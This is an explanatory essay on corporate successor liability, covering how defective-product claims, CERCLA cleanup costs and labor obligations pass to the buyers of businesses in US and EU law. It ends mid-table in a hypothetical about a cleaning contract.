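Suppose that Dalton Saw makes only table saws, in a single factory. In 2020 it sells its assets to Mercer Tools for cash, pays its known debts, gives the rest of the money to its shareholders and dissolves. In 2023 the guard on a saw that Dalton made in 2015 fails, and a carpenter loses two fingers. He could prove Dalton liable if it still existed. Under the traditional rule Mercer owes him nothing, but under the newer theories its liability depends on what Mercer did with the business.

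| After the sale | Continuity of enterprise, as in Michigan | Product-line theory, as in California |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer keeps the factory, managers and staff, pays Dalton's suppliers and goes on making the saws | Liable | Liable |
| Mercer does the same, but soon switches the factory from saws to drill presses | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Mercer takes the designs, tooling, brand and customer list, and makes the saws in its own factory with its own staff | Not liable | Probably liable |
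| Mercer does the same as in the first row, but Dalton stays in existence with enough money to pay | Not liable | Not liable |

Cupp and Frost's *Successor Liability for Defective Products* explains that the continuity-of-enterprise theory does not require the buyer to keep making the same product, although doing so helps to show that the business carried on. The product-line theory requires the buyer to keep making it, but the buyer need not have taken over the business as a going concern.

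A 1981 Michigan case that Kuney describes resembles the third row. The buyer had acquired only 8 percent of a bankrupt manufacturer's assets but presented itself as the manufacturer's continuation. The state's Court of Appeals did not hold the buyer liable, observing that doing so would in effect adopt the broader product-line theory. The buyer might have avoided liability in a product-line state too. Washington requires the transfer of substantially all the seller's assets, and Kuney found few if any reported decisions that applied the theory to a buyer of just one of a seller's many product lines. Mercer is more exposed because Dalton made only saws.

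The fourth row has the same answer for similar reasons. In Michigan, the claim fails under Foster if the predecessor is solvent. California's highest court later described Ray's three justifications as "conditions", and a carpenter who can collect from Dalton doesn't meet the one that requires a lost remedy.

### The Restatement's answer

The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatements, rejected both theories in its 1997 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 12, a company that buys a manufacturer's assets is liable for the manufacturer's defective products only in the four traditional cases. According to Cupp and Frost, the accompanying notes called the broader theories "unfair and socially wasteful" and said that courts had overwhelmingly rejected them after a burst of interest in the late 1970s and early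 1980s.

Section 13 makes a successor liable for its own failure to warn. The successor must service the old products, or have a similar relationship with their owners from which it may profit, and a reasonable company in its place would have warned them. Whether a warning was reasonable depends on what the successor knew or should have known about the danger, whether it could identify and reach the owners, and whether the danger was serious enough to justify the effort. A successor can therefore owe damages under section 13 even when it is not liable under section 12.

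Michigan takes a similar approach. In Foster, the injured worker also argued that Cone-Blanchard should have warned her employer about the machine. The Michigan Supreme Court said that being a successor does not by itself create a duty to warn. It would look for knowledge of the defect, a continuing relationship with the customer, and a service agreement or actual repairs on the machine. The worker could show only that Cone-Blanchard had access to the old customer lists, that one of its business cards was at her workplace, and that there had been two earlier lawsuits over similar machines. No court had found the machines in those lawsuits defective, so her claim failed.

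The claim is just as hard to win when the product is an aircraft. Campbell describes four suits over crashes in Australia, Ireland and Bolivia. In each, the victims' side argued that M7 Aerospace, which had bought assets of the planes' bankrupt manufacturer, should have warned about defects. All four failed because M7 had too little connection with the particular plane or its operator.

These rules give a cautious buyer some reason to avoid dealing with the seller's old customers, since a buyer that repairs old machines and knows where they are is the buyer most likely to owe a warning. That is unfortunate, because such a buyer is also best placed to prevent injuries.

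### How many states follow each theory?

Cupp had tested the Restatement's account in a 1999 article and found eighteen states that applied only the traditional exceptions and thirteen that had adopted one of the broader theories. The thirteen had 43 percent of the American population and the eighteen had 38 percent. In their later article, he and Frost counted nineteen traditional states and twelve broader ones as of mid-2006, with the rest undecided. The Alaska Supreme Court had adopted continuity of enterprise in 2001, in a case about a defective rifle, and a bill in the state legislature to reverse that decision failed. New York's highest court rejected the product-line theory in 2006, in a case about a sawmill, partly because it feared for small businesses.

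Cupp favors the broader theories, but his figures are good evidence that the Restatement exaggerated how thoroughly courts had rejected them. The Restatement was more accurate about their future. Cupp and Frost found only two state supreme courts, Alaska's and Mississippi's, that had newly endorsed either theory for defective products since 1997. Mississippi's court approved the product-line theory in a case whose facts did not satisfy it, and Butler Snow treats that discussion as a nonbinding remark.

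Surveys also disagree about individual states, so any count depends on how much weight one gives to trial courts, old federal decisions and passing remarks. A cautious count looks like this:

- **Product-line theory: seven states.** Cupp and Frost and Campbell both list California, Connecticut, Mississippi, New Jersey, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington. Connecticut's place rests on trial court decisions, and Mississippi's on the remark just described.
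- **Continuity of enterprise: three clear states.** These are Alabama, Alaska and Michigan. Cupp and Frost add Mississippi, Ohio and South Carolina, but elsewhere in the article they describe Ohio as uncommitted, and South Carolina's place rests on a 1977 federal decision. Campbell cites a survey that includes New Hampshire and New York, although New Hampshire's highest court had rejected the theory in 2003 and New York's had left the question open.
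- **Traditional exceptions only: at least nineteen states.** That is the 2006 figure, and it includes Florida, Illinois and Texas. Most of the remaining states had not clearly chosen a side.

The minority rule still affects buyers in other states. K&L Gates reports that California, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington, all with active asbestos litigation, continue to apply the product-line theory. Courts usually apply the law of the state where the liability arose, so an Illinois company that buys a ladder maker with customers nationwide may owe full damages for a fall in Los Angeles but nothing for the same fall in Chicago.

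## When does liability for pollution follow a business to its buyer?

Under the main American cleanup statute, liability for pollution follows a business to its buyer in roughly the same situations as ordinary debts. During the 1990s some federal courts went further and made buyers pay because they had carried on the polluter's business. Most appeals courts that have considered that approach now reject it.

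Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) in 1980. It allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from those responsible. They include the present owner or operator of the site, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, and anyone who arranged for the waste to go there. They can be liable even if they took reasonable care and the dumping was legal at the time, and a court can make one of them pay the whole bill.

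A company that buys polluted land can be liable simply because it owns the land. The harder cases are those where the buyer takes the business but not the land, or where the seller sent its waste to someone else's landfill. Congress made corporations liable but did not address companies that later take over a corporation's business.

Judges concluded that successors could be liable anyway. They relied partly on a general federal rule of interpretation, under which a reference to a company also covers its "successors and assigns". They also reasoned that Congress knew the ordinary law of mergers and expected it to apply. In a 1988 case summarized by the Environmental Law Reporter (1988), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company that merges with a polluter takes on its cleanup liability. Every federal appeals court that has considered the question has agreed that successors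 can be liable.

In asset purchases, judges had to decide whether state law or a single federal rule defined a successor. They also had to decide whether to keep the four traditional exceptions or adopt a broader test called substantial continuity, which depends on whether the operation stayed essentially the same. That test comes from labor law and closely resembles the one Michigan adopted for injured workers in Turner.

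### The transformer company that moved

The clearest success for the broader test was the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Carolina Transformer Company* (1992). Carolina Transformer repaired electrical transformers on a swampy site near Fayetteville, North Carolina, where oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, spilled onto the ground. In 1978 state officials found related chemicals in nearby wells. The next year Kenneth Strother, a director of the company and the son of its sole shareholder, Dewey Strother, helped set up a new company, FayTranCo.

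In January 1984, eleven days after the state fined Carolina Transformer $35,000, the company transferred its vehicles, shop equipment and surplus copper to FayTranCo. The EPA ordered a cleanup in March, the company ignored the order, and the agency did the work itself in August. By the end of the year, FayTranCo had everything except the polluted land and its buildings.

The traditional exception for mere continuation did not apply, because Dewey Strother owned all of Carolina Transformer and none of FayTranCo, which belonged to Kenneth and his sister. Yet FayTranCo paid Dewey $60,000 a year in rent, he could write checks on its account, and he had asked for an office with a large window overlooking the shop. Judge Widener's opinion instead applied eight factors, none of which concerns share ownership.

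| Factor | What happened at FayTranCo |
|---|---|
| Same employees | Nearly all moved over, with the same jobs, pay and accrued leave |
| Same supervisors | Most did, and Kenneth Strother was president of both companies |
| Same facilities in the same place | No, it used a new building elsewhere |
| Same product | Largely, though it shifted from rebuilding transformers to making new ones |
| Same name | No |
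| Same assets | Yes, apart from the polluted site |
| Same general operations | Yes, with many of the same customers and salespeople |
| Presented itself as the same business | Yes, customers who owed money received notices that Carolina Transformer was changing its name |

FayTranCo lost even though it had a new name and address. Widener saw the move as part of an apparent attempt to get away from the contaminated site, physically and legally. FayTranCo also argued that it had never taken on the salvage work that caused the pollution. Widener answered that accepting this argument would let a polluter escape liability by moving everything except its dirty operations to a new company.

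The trial judge held FayTranCo and both Strothers liable for the EPA's costs of about $978,000 and, because they had ignored the cleanup order, for three times that amount in punitive damages. The Fourth Circuit upheld the whole award of about $3.9 million. The Strothers were liable as operators in their own right, not as successors, because each had authority over the site when the oil spilled.

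The case supports the broader test, because under the traditional one a father could have avoided liability by putting the new company's shares in his children's names. The fraud exception might also have made FayTranCo liable. It had covered part of what it owed for the assets with fake invoices for parts it never sold, and it resold three of the vehicles for substantially more than it had paid. But Widener did not rest the decision on fraud, and his eight factors could also apply to a buyer who had done nothing suspicious.

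### Why courts retreated

The decision that changed the law, the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), involved a parent company rather than a buyer of assets. The government wanted the parent, then called CPC, to pay for pollution at a Michigan chemical plant owned by its subsidiary. The trial judge had held CPC liable because it chose the subsidiary's board and filled its senior posts with CPC officials, and because another CPC official influenced the subsidiary's environmental policy.

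The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. A parent company ordinarily doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts. The main exception is that a court may "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between the two companies, when the owner has misused that separation, for example to commit fraud. The Court reasoned that because nothing in CERCLA changed these rules, courts could not invent a looser one for pollution cases. A parent could still be liable for its own conduct if it had helped to run the polluting plant, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider this.

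Five years later the Second Circuit's *State of New York v. National Services Industries, Inc* (2003) applied the same reasoning to a sale of assets. In 1978 Serv-All, which rented and dry-cleaned work clothes, sent several drums of waste containing a cleaning solvent to a landfill in Islip, New York. In 1988 National Service Industries (NSI) bought Serv-All's customer contracts, trucks and name for about $2.2 million, and Serv-All went into liquidation. NSI kept the drivers, the telephone number and the name on the letterhead. By September 2001 New York State had spent at least $10.9 million cleaning up the landfill, nearly five times what NSI had paid.

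The trial judge held NSI liable because it had substantially continued Serv-All's business. He followed a 1996 Second Circuit decision, *B.F. Goodrich v. Betkoski*, which had adopted this broader test because it served the statute's goals better than the traditional one. Chief Judge Walker held that *Betkoski* was no longer good law after *Bestfoods*. New York argued that substantial continuity was only a refinement of the traditional exception for mere continuation. Walker replied that only a handful of states had adopted the test, so it was not well enough established to be part of the ordinary law that Congress had left in place. He acknowledged that the answer might change if many more states adopted it. The Second Circuit set aside the judgment against NSI and returned the case to the trial court.

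The Supreme Court did not discuss successors in Bestfoods, so extending its reasoning from parent companies to buyers is open to challenge. Slaughter (2003), in *Corporate Successor Liability Law Under CERCLA*, argued that courts were wrong to use Bestfoods against the broader test and that doing so undermined the statute's aggressive goals. But the analogy is sound, because in both situations a court must decide when one company pays for another's pollution, and in both Congress left the ordinary rules alone. The Fourth Circuit had treated the gap in the statute as room to pursue the statute's purpose of making polluters pay instead of the public, but after Bestfoods judges treated it as a reason to keep the existing rules.

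Judge Leval agreed with Walker but wrote separately because he thought the trial judge had also misunderstood the broader test. In his view, courts had used that test to stop polluters from evading the statute and had never meant continuity alone to be enough for liability. He compared FayTranCo with the buyer in *United States v. Mexico Feed & Seed Co.*, an Eighth Circuit case, also from 1992. That buyer had taken over a competitor's waste-oil business and kept it running. The Eighth Circuit refused to hold the buyer liable, since it had paid an adequate price and did not know about the seller's leaking tanks.

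Leval also thought that basing liability on continuity alone would be unfair to honest buyers. Companies that dump waste illegally often do it at night and keep no records, so a careful buyer may find no sign of it. The buyer could pay $1 million for a business and later owe $10 million. If buyers faced that risk, they would offer less or buy the equipment piecemeal, and the seller's workers would lose their jobs. Insurance would only partly solve the problem, because cleanup can cost more than a policy covers and every buyer would have to pay the premiums.

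Leval's reading explains the results better than the eight factors do. In Carolina Transformer, the new name and new address pointed against liability, but they were either treated as further evidence of avoidance or made no difference. But a test that depends on evasion overlaps heavily with the fraud exception, and it would leave the public paying for the cleanup whenever a polluter sold honestly and then dissolved. Leval recognized that Congress might want a wider rule and could write one into the statute.

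### State law or one federal rule?

Rejecting the broader test left open whose version of the traditional exceptions applies, which was the main dispute in the Third Circuit's *United States v. General Battery Corporation, Inc.* (2005).

Price Battery made lead-acid batteries in Hamburg, Pennsylvania, and dumped the broken casings around the town. In 1966 its only shareholder, William Price, sold most of its assets to General Battery for $2.95 million in cash, 100,000 General Battery shares worth about $1 million, and a seat on the board. General Battery kept the plant running with the same managers and workers, and Price Battery dissolved. The EPA discovered the contamination in the 1990s, and in 2000 General Battery merged with Exide, another battery maker. The government sued for its cleanup costs, and the parties later agreed on a figure of about $6.5 million for the work already done.

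All three judges found a de facto merger. The only close question was whether Price's 4.537 percent of General Battery was enough for continuity of ownership. Chief Judge Scirica thought it was, because the owner needed to keep only some interest in his old assets, and Price's stake was about as large as those of General Battery's two founders. Exide objected that nobody in 1966 could have expected this liability. Scirica answered that the merger test was hardly a surprise, and that Congress had deliberately made CERCLA retroactive.

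The judges disagreed about where the test came from. Scirica applied a single federal rule, which he took from the law of most states. He gave several reasons:

- States differ on important points. A New Jersey court, for example, has found a de facto merger without the continuity of ownership that New York usually requires.
- When the governing state is uncertain, the parties spend money arguing about it, although Congress wanted them to settle early.
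- Buyers of old industrial sites need to be able to predict what they will owe.

Judge Rendell would have applied Pennsylvania law. She relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1994 and 1997 about failed banks, which allow courts to replace state law only where it seriously conflicts with a specific federal policy. Wanting uniform rules was not enough, since any use of state law produces some variation. Pennsylvania's rule already made Exide pay, so there was no need to replace it.

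Rendell has the better argument on the Supreme Court's decisions, and Scirica's rule is less uniform than it sounds. Scirica conceded that the majority standard was "somewhat unsettled" on how small a shareholding could be, so a federal judge who relies on what most states do will face the same uncertainty. But he had a realistic worry, which the Third Circuit had raised in 1988, that polluters could arrange their sales under the laws of states that protect buyers. The Ninth Circuit later doubted that any state would make itself a haven for polluters, but Texas already shields most buyers of assets, for reasons unrelated to pollution. The First Circuit's approach deals with this better than either Scirica's or the Ninth Circuit's, because it applies state law except where that law is hostile to the purposes of CERCLA.

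State law doesn't always favor buyers. Walker noted that applying state law could help the government where the state has adopted substantial continuity. State law could therefore bring this broader test back in a few states, even though federal judges have abandoned it.

### Where the circuits stand

The Department of Justice's June 2006 brief in *Exide Techs. v. United States*, which asked the Supreme Court not to hear Exide's appeal, listed the First, Second, Third and Ninth Circuits as having rejected the substantial continuity test. The government had stopped defending the test when General Battery reached the Third Circuit. The brief also cited the Fourth Circuit's adoption of the test in 1992 and mentioned no later decision withdrawing it.

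The remaining positions are less clear. According to FindLaw's *CERCLA Successor Liability*, the Sixth Circuit applied Michigan law in 1994 and refused to extend the state's continuity-of-enterprise theory to pollution. *United States v. General Battery Corp* (2006), a note in the Tulane Environmental Law Journal, reports that the Eighth Circuit thought federal law was "probably" the right choice.

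| Circuit | Whose law defines a successor? | Substantial continuity |
|---|---|---|
| First | State law, unless hostile to CERCLA | Rejected in 2001 |
| Second | Federal law in 1997, but in doubt since 2003 | Adopted in 1996, rejected in 2003 |
| Third | One federal rule, based on most states' law | Rejected in 2005 |
| Fourth | One federal rule | Adopted in 1992, before Bestfoods |
| Sixth | State law | Rejected under Michigan law in 1994 |
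| Eighth | Probably federal law | Discussed in 1992, but the good-faith buyer was not liable |
| Ninth | Inclined toward state law, without deciding | Rejected in a decision first issued in 1997 |

The Ninth Circuit's decision came before Bestfoods (1998) and relied on the Supreme Court's two banking cases, so the retreat had already started. Bestfoods gave the other circuits a reason to retreat based on CERCLA itself.

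The traditional exceptions can still make a buyer liable decades after a purchase. Winston & Strawn's *Court Finds Successor Corporation Liable for CERCLA Response Costs* describes a California mine contaminated with arsenic and cadmium. In 1952, a company called Sterling bought all the assets of the mine's owner and agreed to take on all its liabilities, and the seller soon dissolved. A federal court held Sterling liable for the cleanup, although Congress did not pass CERCLA until 28 years after the sale. Sterling's promise was broad enough to cover a liability that did not yet exist, and the court also found that the purchase was a de facto merger.

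## When must a new employer honor the old employer's obligations?

In the United States, a new employer that keeps a business running and staffs it mostly with the old workers must bargain with their union, but it usually doesn't have to honor the contract the union signed with the old employer. In the European Union, the workers' individual employment contracts pass to the new employer automatically.

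American labor law still uses the substantial continuity test, which the Second Circuit abandoned in pollution cases. But a new employer that meets the test does not take on everything the old one owed. It may have to arbitrate old disputes, bargain with the union or remedy an illegal firing by the old employer, and the conditions differ for each.

### The duty to arbitrate

In October 1961 the publisher Interscience merged into a larger one, John Wiley & Sons. Interscience had about 80 employees, and a union represented 40 of them under a collective agreement, its contract with the employer on their pay and conditions. Wiley had about 300 employees and no union. It treated the agreement as ended, but the union claimed that the Interscience workers were still entitled to their seniority, severance pay, vacation pay and pension contributions. The union asked for arbitration, in which a neutral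 outsider settles the dispute.

In *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required Wiley to arbitrate. Justice Harlan accepted that ordinary contract law does not bind a successor that never consented, but he saw a collective agreement as closer to a code for a whole workplace. Owners negotiate mergers without the workers, who may lose a great deal, and Harlan thought arbitration would ease the change better than a strike.

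The union had also relied on New York's merger statute, which, like Delaware's, passed all the absorbed company's debts to the surviving company. Harlan applied federal labor law instead, which let him hold Wiley to the duty to arbitrate without deciding whether it had taken on any other obligations. He left the arbitrator to decide which of the old terms, if any, still bound Wiley.

Harlan warned that the duty to arbitrate would not survive every change of ownership, and ten years later the Court decided a case in which it did not. In *Howard Johnson Co. v. Hotel Employees* (1974), the hotel and restaurant chain had bought the equipment of a restaurant and motor lodge in Michigan from the Grissom family, who employed 53 people. Howard Johnson opened with 45 employees, only nine of whom had worked for the Grissoms. The Court refused to order arbitration because so few of the workers had carried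 over and because the Grissoms' companies still existed and had assets, so the union could pursue the employer that had signed the agreement.

### Bargaining without the old contract

In 1967 the security firm Wackenhut lost its contract to guard a Lockheed aircraft plant at a California airport. Its competitor Burns took over on July 1 with 42 guards, 27 of whom had worked for Wackenhut. Wackenhut's guards had voted for a union in February, and the union had signed a three-year agreement with Wackenhut in April. Burns knew about the agreement before it won the work, but it refused to deal with the union and told the guards that they had to join a different one.

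The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law in most private workplaces, ordered Burns to bargain with the guards' union and to honor Wackenhut's agreement. In *NLRB v. Burns International Security Services* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld only the order to bargain. Five of the nine justices thought Burns had to bargain, and all nine thought the agreement did not bind it.

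Justice White's opinion based the duty to bargain on Burns's own hiring. The law requires an employer to bargain with a union that represents most of its workers in a particular group, and Burns had chosen to fill most of the jobs with guards whom the union represented. Burns had bought nothing from Wackenhut and had no dealings with it. In that sense it inherited very little. Any employer with the same workforce would have had the same duty, and the guards' vote for the union remained valid after the change of employer.

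White gave several reasons for not binding the new employer to the old agreement. The labor statute requires employers and unions to negotiate but does not force either side to accept a term. An investor may be willing to rescue a failing business only if they can reorganize the work. The old terms can also be unfair to the union, which may have made concessions to a struggling employer that it would not make to a rich one.

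A footnote in the opinion also describes a case about maintenance work at an Air Force base, which the government put out to bid every year. The Board had noticed that a contractor that expects to lose the next bid has less reason to bargain hard, because it could agree to a large raise and leave its successor to pay for it.

The Board argued that workers would lose the benefits they had just won if the new employer were not bound. In Burns, the guards' three-year agreement had lasted about two months. A customer can get cheaper guards by changing contractors, even if nobody intends to break a promise. The worry about generous terms is a good reason not to bind successors on contracts that go out to bid every year. It is less convincing when a buyer purchases a whole business, because the buyer can read the agreement and pay less for the business.

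A new employer can still take on the old agreement by consenting to it, and White said the Board might find consent in the facts of a particular merger or purchase. The new employer does not have to hire any of the old workers, but it may not turn them away because they belong to a union.

### The "perfectly clear" successor

After Burns, a new employer can normally set its own starting pay and then bargain. White made an exception when it is "perfectly clear" that the new employer plans to keep all the workers in the group. In that case, the employer should consult the union before it sets the terms.

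The Board soon read the exception narrowly. Under *Spruce Up Corp.* (1974), it applies when a new employer misleads workers into thinking it will keep them all on the same terms, or invites them to take jobs without clearly announcing that the terms will change. An employer that announces a pay cut along with its job offers avoids the exception, even if every worker accepts. The exception helps workers who would have looked for other jobs had they known about the change, but it does little to protect their pay.

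That remains the basic rule. For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases, so it had little chance to revise the rule.

### Repairing the old employer's wrongs

Kenneth Baker sold and delivered soft drinks for Golden State Bottling, which fired him in August 1963 for union activity. The next year the National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to rehire him with back pay. During the litigation that followed, Golden State sold the business to All American Beverages, which kept running it with the same staff and supervisors. The Board then ordered All American to rehire Baker and held both companies liable for his back pay.

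In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, more than ten years after Baker lost his job. The Board had found that All American knew about the case when it bought the business, though it had not fired Baker and was not a front for the old owners. The manager who fired Baker had followed the litigation closely, and the purchase was conditional on his staying on. He and Golden State's president denied telling All American about the case, but the Board's examiner did not believe them.

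The Board had changed its position three times on whether such a buyer should pay: no in 1944, yes in 1947, no in 1954 and yes again in 1967. In 1967 it reasoned that the new owner is usually the one able to give the worker his job back. A buyer that knows about the claim can also protect itself by paying less for the business or by making the seller promise to cover the cost. Keeping the seller liable too protects the worker if the buyer goes bankrupt.

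Burns also knew about the old agreement, so knowledge alone can't explain why it escaped that agreement while All American had to rehire Baker. The kind of burden explains the difference better. Baker's claim concerned one job and a sum that a buyer could estimate, while the guards' agreement would have controlled hiring, firing, pay and work assignments for nearly three years. The statute also lets the Board order employers to undo illegal acts but bars it from writing their contracts.

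### Counting the workers in Fall River

Sterlingwale dyed and finished textiles in Fall River, Massachusetts, for over thirty years. In February 1982 it laid off all its production workers, and by late summer it had gone out of business. One of its former vice presidents and the president of a major customer then formed the Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corporation. It acquired most of Sterlingwale's real estate and machinery and began hiring in September. On October 19 the union that had represented Sterlingwale's workers asked the new company to bargain, and it refused.

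Whether it had to bargain depended partly on when the Board counted its workers.

| Date | Former Sterlingwale workers | All workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982, when the union asked to bargain | 18 | 21 | 86% |
| Mid-January 1983, with one full shift | 36 | 55 | 65% |
| Mid-April 1983, with two full shifts | 52 or 53 | 107 | 49% |

The Board checked whether the union had a majority once the company had a "substantial and representative complement" of workers, meaning that it had filled most kinds of job, started normal production and hired more than half of the people it would eventually need. The company reached that point in mid-January. It had wanted the Board to wait until it had hired everyone it needed, when the union would have been one or two workers short of a majority. The Board also treated the union's October request as still standing, so the union didn't have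 to guess when to ask again.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Board in *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987). Justice Blackmun thought the company's proposal ignored the workers who had already chosen a union and now had nobody to represent them. He also doubted that a full workforce was any easier to identify, given the "expansionist dreams" of new entrepreneurs. The drawback is that about fifty people who joined between January and April had no part in choosing the union, although workers who no longer want a union can ask for a vote to remove it.

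Before counting anyone, the Board has to find substantial continuity. It considers whether:

- the business is essentially the same
- the workers do the same jobs in the same conditions under the same supervisors
- the production process, the products and most of the customers are the same

Blackmun explained that the Board assesses all of this by asking whether the workers who were kept on would understandably see their jobs as "essentially unaltered". Eight of the company's twelve supervisors had been supervisors at Sterlingwale, and the dyers used the same machines in the same building.

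Justice Powell, writing for three dissenters, found the evidence of a break overwhelming. Production had stopped for about seven months. Sterlingwale had done 60 to 70 percent of its business by buying cloth, dyeing it and selling it. The new company dropped that work and only dyed cloth its customers owned. It had not bought Sterlingwale's name, goodwill or customer lists, or taken on its debts.

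Powell's points would matter a great deal if a creditor were trying to collect one of Sterlingwale's debts. They matter less here because the rule protects the workers' choice of a union, and a change in who owns the cloth makes little difference to the workers dyeing it. Still, a new owner can change a business enough to weaken the case that it is a successor. In a later case on FindLaw, the steel company CitiSteel had made significant changes to both a mill and its product before reopening it. The appeals court found too little evidence for the Board's conclusion that CitiSteel was a successor.

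The size of the old workforce made no difference in Fall River. Sterlingwale had laid off more than 150 people, and the new company had rehired fewer than a quarter of them by January. After Burns, lawyers were unsure whether a successor had to hire most of its predecessor's workers or merely fill most of its own jobs with them. The Board adopted the second reading, and the appeals courts approved. Blackmun noted this without ruling on it, because neither side had raised the issue.

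Blackmun's opinion also relied on deference to the Board's reasonable interpretations of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is unclear. The Court said this did not undo earlier decisions that relied on deference, so the rules in *Fall River* survive. But the Board would now find it harder to defend a new rule.

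### Europe: the contract follows the work

The EU protects workers through the Acquired Rights Directive, which each member state must implement through its own legislation. The directive dates from 1977, and its current version is Directive 2001/23/EC. It applies when an "economic entity", an organized group of people or assets that carries on an activity, passes to a new employer and keeps its identity.

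If the EU's Acquired Rights Directive applies, each worker's contract moves to the new employer on the day of the transfer, along with unpaid wages and length of service. Company pension rights normally do not transfer. The new employer must also observe the existing collective agreement until it ends or another replaces it, although member states may shorten that period to as little as one year. The transfer itself is not a valid reason to dismiss anyone, but the employer can still dismiss people for economic, technical or organizational reasons that require changes in the workforce.

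The EU's Court of Justice set out the test for identity in *Spijkers* (1986), which concerned a Dutch slaughterhouse that had closed before its sale. The buyer took on all the employees except Mr. Spijkers and one other. National courts have to weigh these factors together:

- the type of business
- whether buildings, equipment and other physical assets moved
- the value of intangible assets, such as goodwill, at the time of the transfer
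- whether the new employer took on most of the workers
- whether the customers moved
- how similar the activity was before and after
- how long it stopped, if it did

Several of these also appear in Fall River, but under EU law the answer decides much more than whether the employer has to bargain.

The test is hardest to apply to work that needs almost no assets. In *Schmidt* (1994), a German bank gave the cleaning of one branch to an outside firm and dismissed Christel Schmidt, its only cleaner there. The Court of Justice held that this could be a transfer even though only one worker was involved and no equipment had moved. Many people took the ruling to mean that whenever a client changed cleaning contractors, the new contractor would have to take on the old one's workers.

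Three years later, in *Süzen* (1997), the Court narrowed its position. Ayse Süzen had cleaned a German school until it replaced her employer with another contractor. The Court held that losing a customer to a competitor is not by itself a transfer. But a business that consists mainly of its workers can be transferred if the new contractor takes on a major part of them, judged by their numbers and skills.

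This makes the result depend on the new contractor's choice. A contractor that hires most of the old team can be bound to employ all of them on their old terms, while one that hires almost nobody owes them nothing. So even a contractor that wants to keep an experienced team has a reason not to hire most of it. Burns creates a similar but weaker incentive, since the American contractor risks only having to bargain. In 2006 Britain avoided the problem by adding a separate rule that generally moves an organized team to the new contractor when a service contract changes hands, even if the contractor wants none of them.

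An employment contract can also be split between new employers. Sonia Govaerts managed cleaning work for the firm ISS in buildings owned by the Belgian city of Ghent. When the city put the work out to bid again, two competitors each won part of it. In *ISS Facility Services* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a full-time contract could be split between them in proportion to the worker's tasks, as long as this was possible and did not make her working conditions worse. If the split did make them worse and her job ended as a result, the new employers would be responsible.

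### When the worker refuses

A worker is a counterparty because she is owed wages, and the directive replaces her debtor without her consent. Grigorios Katsikas, a restaurant employee, refused to work for the man who had taken over the restaurant. In *Katsikas* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the directive cannot force anyone to work for an employer he has not freely chosen.

But the Court let member states decide whether a worker who refuses keeps her old job. In Germany, she stays with the old employer, which may be able to dismiss her if it has no work for her. In Britain, which kept these rules after leaving the EU, objecting normally ends the job without counting as a dismissal. The worker's right is therefore much weaker than that of a creditor, who can keep the original debtor bound by refusing a novation.

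### Do later pay raises bind the new employer?

Some contracts set pay at whatever a national negotiating body agrees from time to time, which lawyers call a dynamic clause. The clause becomes static if the new employer owes only the pay rates in force on the day of the transfer.

The London borough of Lewisham had clauses of this kind in the contracts of its leisure center staff. It outsourced the service in 2002, and in 2004 the work passed to Parkwood Leisure, a private company. Local authorities and unions then agreed on new raises, which Parkwood refused to pay because it was not part of the negotiations and could not join them. In *Alemo-Herron* (2013), the Court of Justice held that member states may not enforce later agreements against a new employer that cannot take part in negotiating them. It relied on the employer's freedom to conduct a business.

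The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that the contract passes unchanged. Private employers may agree to follow pay scales that others negotiate, and Parkwood could have allowed for the clause when it took on the work. The better argument for Parkwood is that nobody can reliably price an open-ended duty to follow other people's decisions. In *Asklepios* (2017), a German hospital case, the Court allowed a dynamic clause to bind the new employer as long as national law let the employer change it, both by agreement with the workers and on its own. This is a sensible compromise because the promise survives the transfer without binding the successor forever.

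### The insolvency exception

The workers' contracts normally do not pass to the new employer if the old one is in bankruptcy or similar proceedings to liquidate its assets under a public authority's supervision. If they did, buyers might avoid failing businesses, and all the jobs would be lost. Member states can choose to protect the workers anyway.

Dutch companies tested the exception with a "pre-pack", in which a future bankruptcy trustee helps arrange the sale of the business before bankruptcy begins. The childcare company Estro, with about 3,600 employees, went bankrupt in July 2014 and sold much of its business the same day to Smallsteps, which took on about 2,600 of them. In *Smallsteps* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to apply the exception because the plan was to keep the business going rather than liquidate it, and because no public authority had properly supervised the preparations.

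In *Heiploeg* (2022), which involved a Dutch seafood company that had received a large cartel fine, the Court was more willing to accept a pre-pack. It held that a sale that keeps the business running can count as liquidation if its main aim is to pay creditors as much as possible while saving jobs. But legislation has to govern the procedure, and the Dutch pre-pack rested only on court practice. This requirement is reasonable because a private arrangement that can take away workers' contracts needs public rules.

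### One cleaning contract under two systems

Suppose Alder Cleaning has 20 full-time cleaners in an office building. A union represents them, and its agreement with Alder sets their pay at 18 an hour, in dollars or euros, for another 18 months. Alder also owes each cleaner 300 in overtime. The building's owner then gives the work to Birch Services, which buys nothing from Alder. Birch hires 12 of the 20 cleaners and offers them 16 an hour. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the lower wage saves Birch 48,000 a year.

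In the United States, the answer depends on how many other cleaners Birch hires. If it adds eight, Alder's former cleaners are 12 out of 20, and Birch probably has to bargain. If it adds 14, they are 12 out of 26, and it doesn't. In the EU, a court would compare the 12 with Alder's 20, however many people Birch employs, and consider whether those 12 include the supervisors or anyone with special skills.

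Hiring 12 of the 20 cleaners might not be enough for a transfer. The Court of Justice has set no percentage, and Germany's Federal Labor Court has held that even 75 percent was too few when the work took little training. If a court finds a transfer, the cleaners are far better off than they would be in the United States.

| | United States, if Birch is a successor | European Union, if there is a transfer |
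|---|---|---|
| Pay of the 12 | Birch may start at 16 if it announces this with the job offers, and must then bargain | Stays at 18 under the existing agreement |
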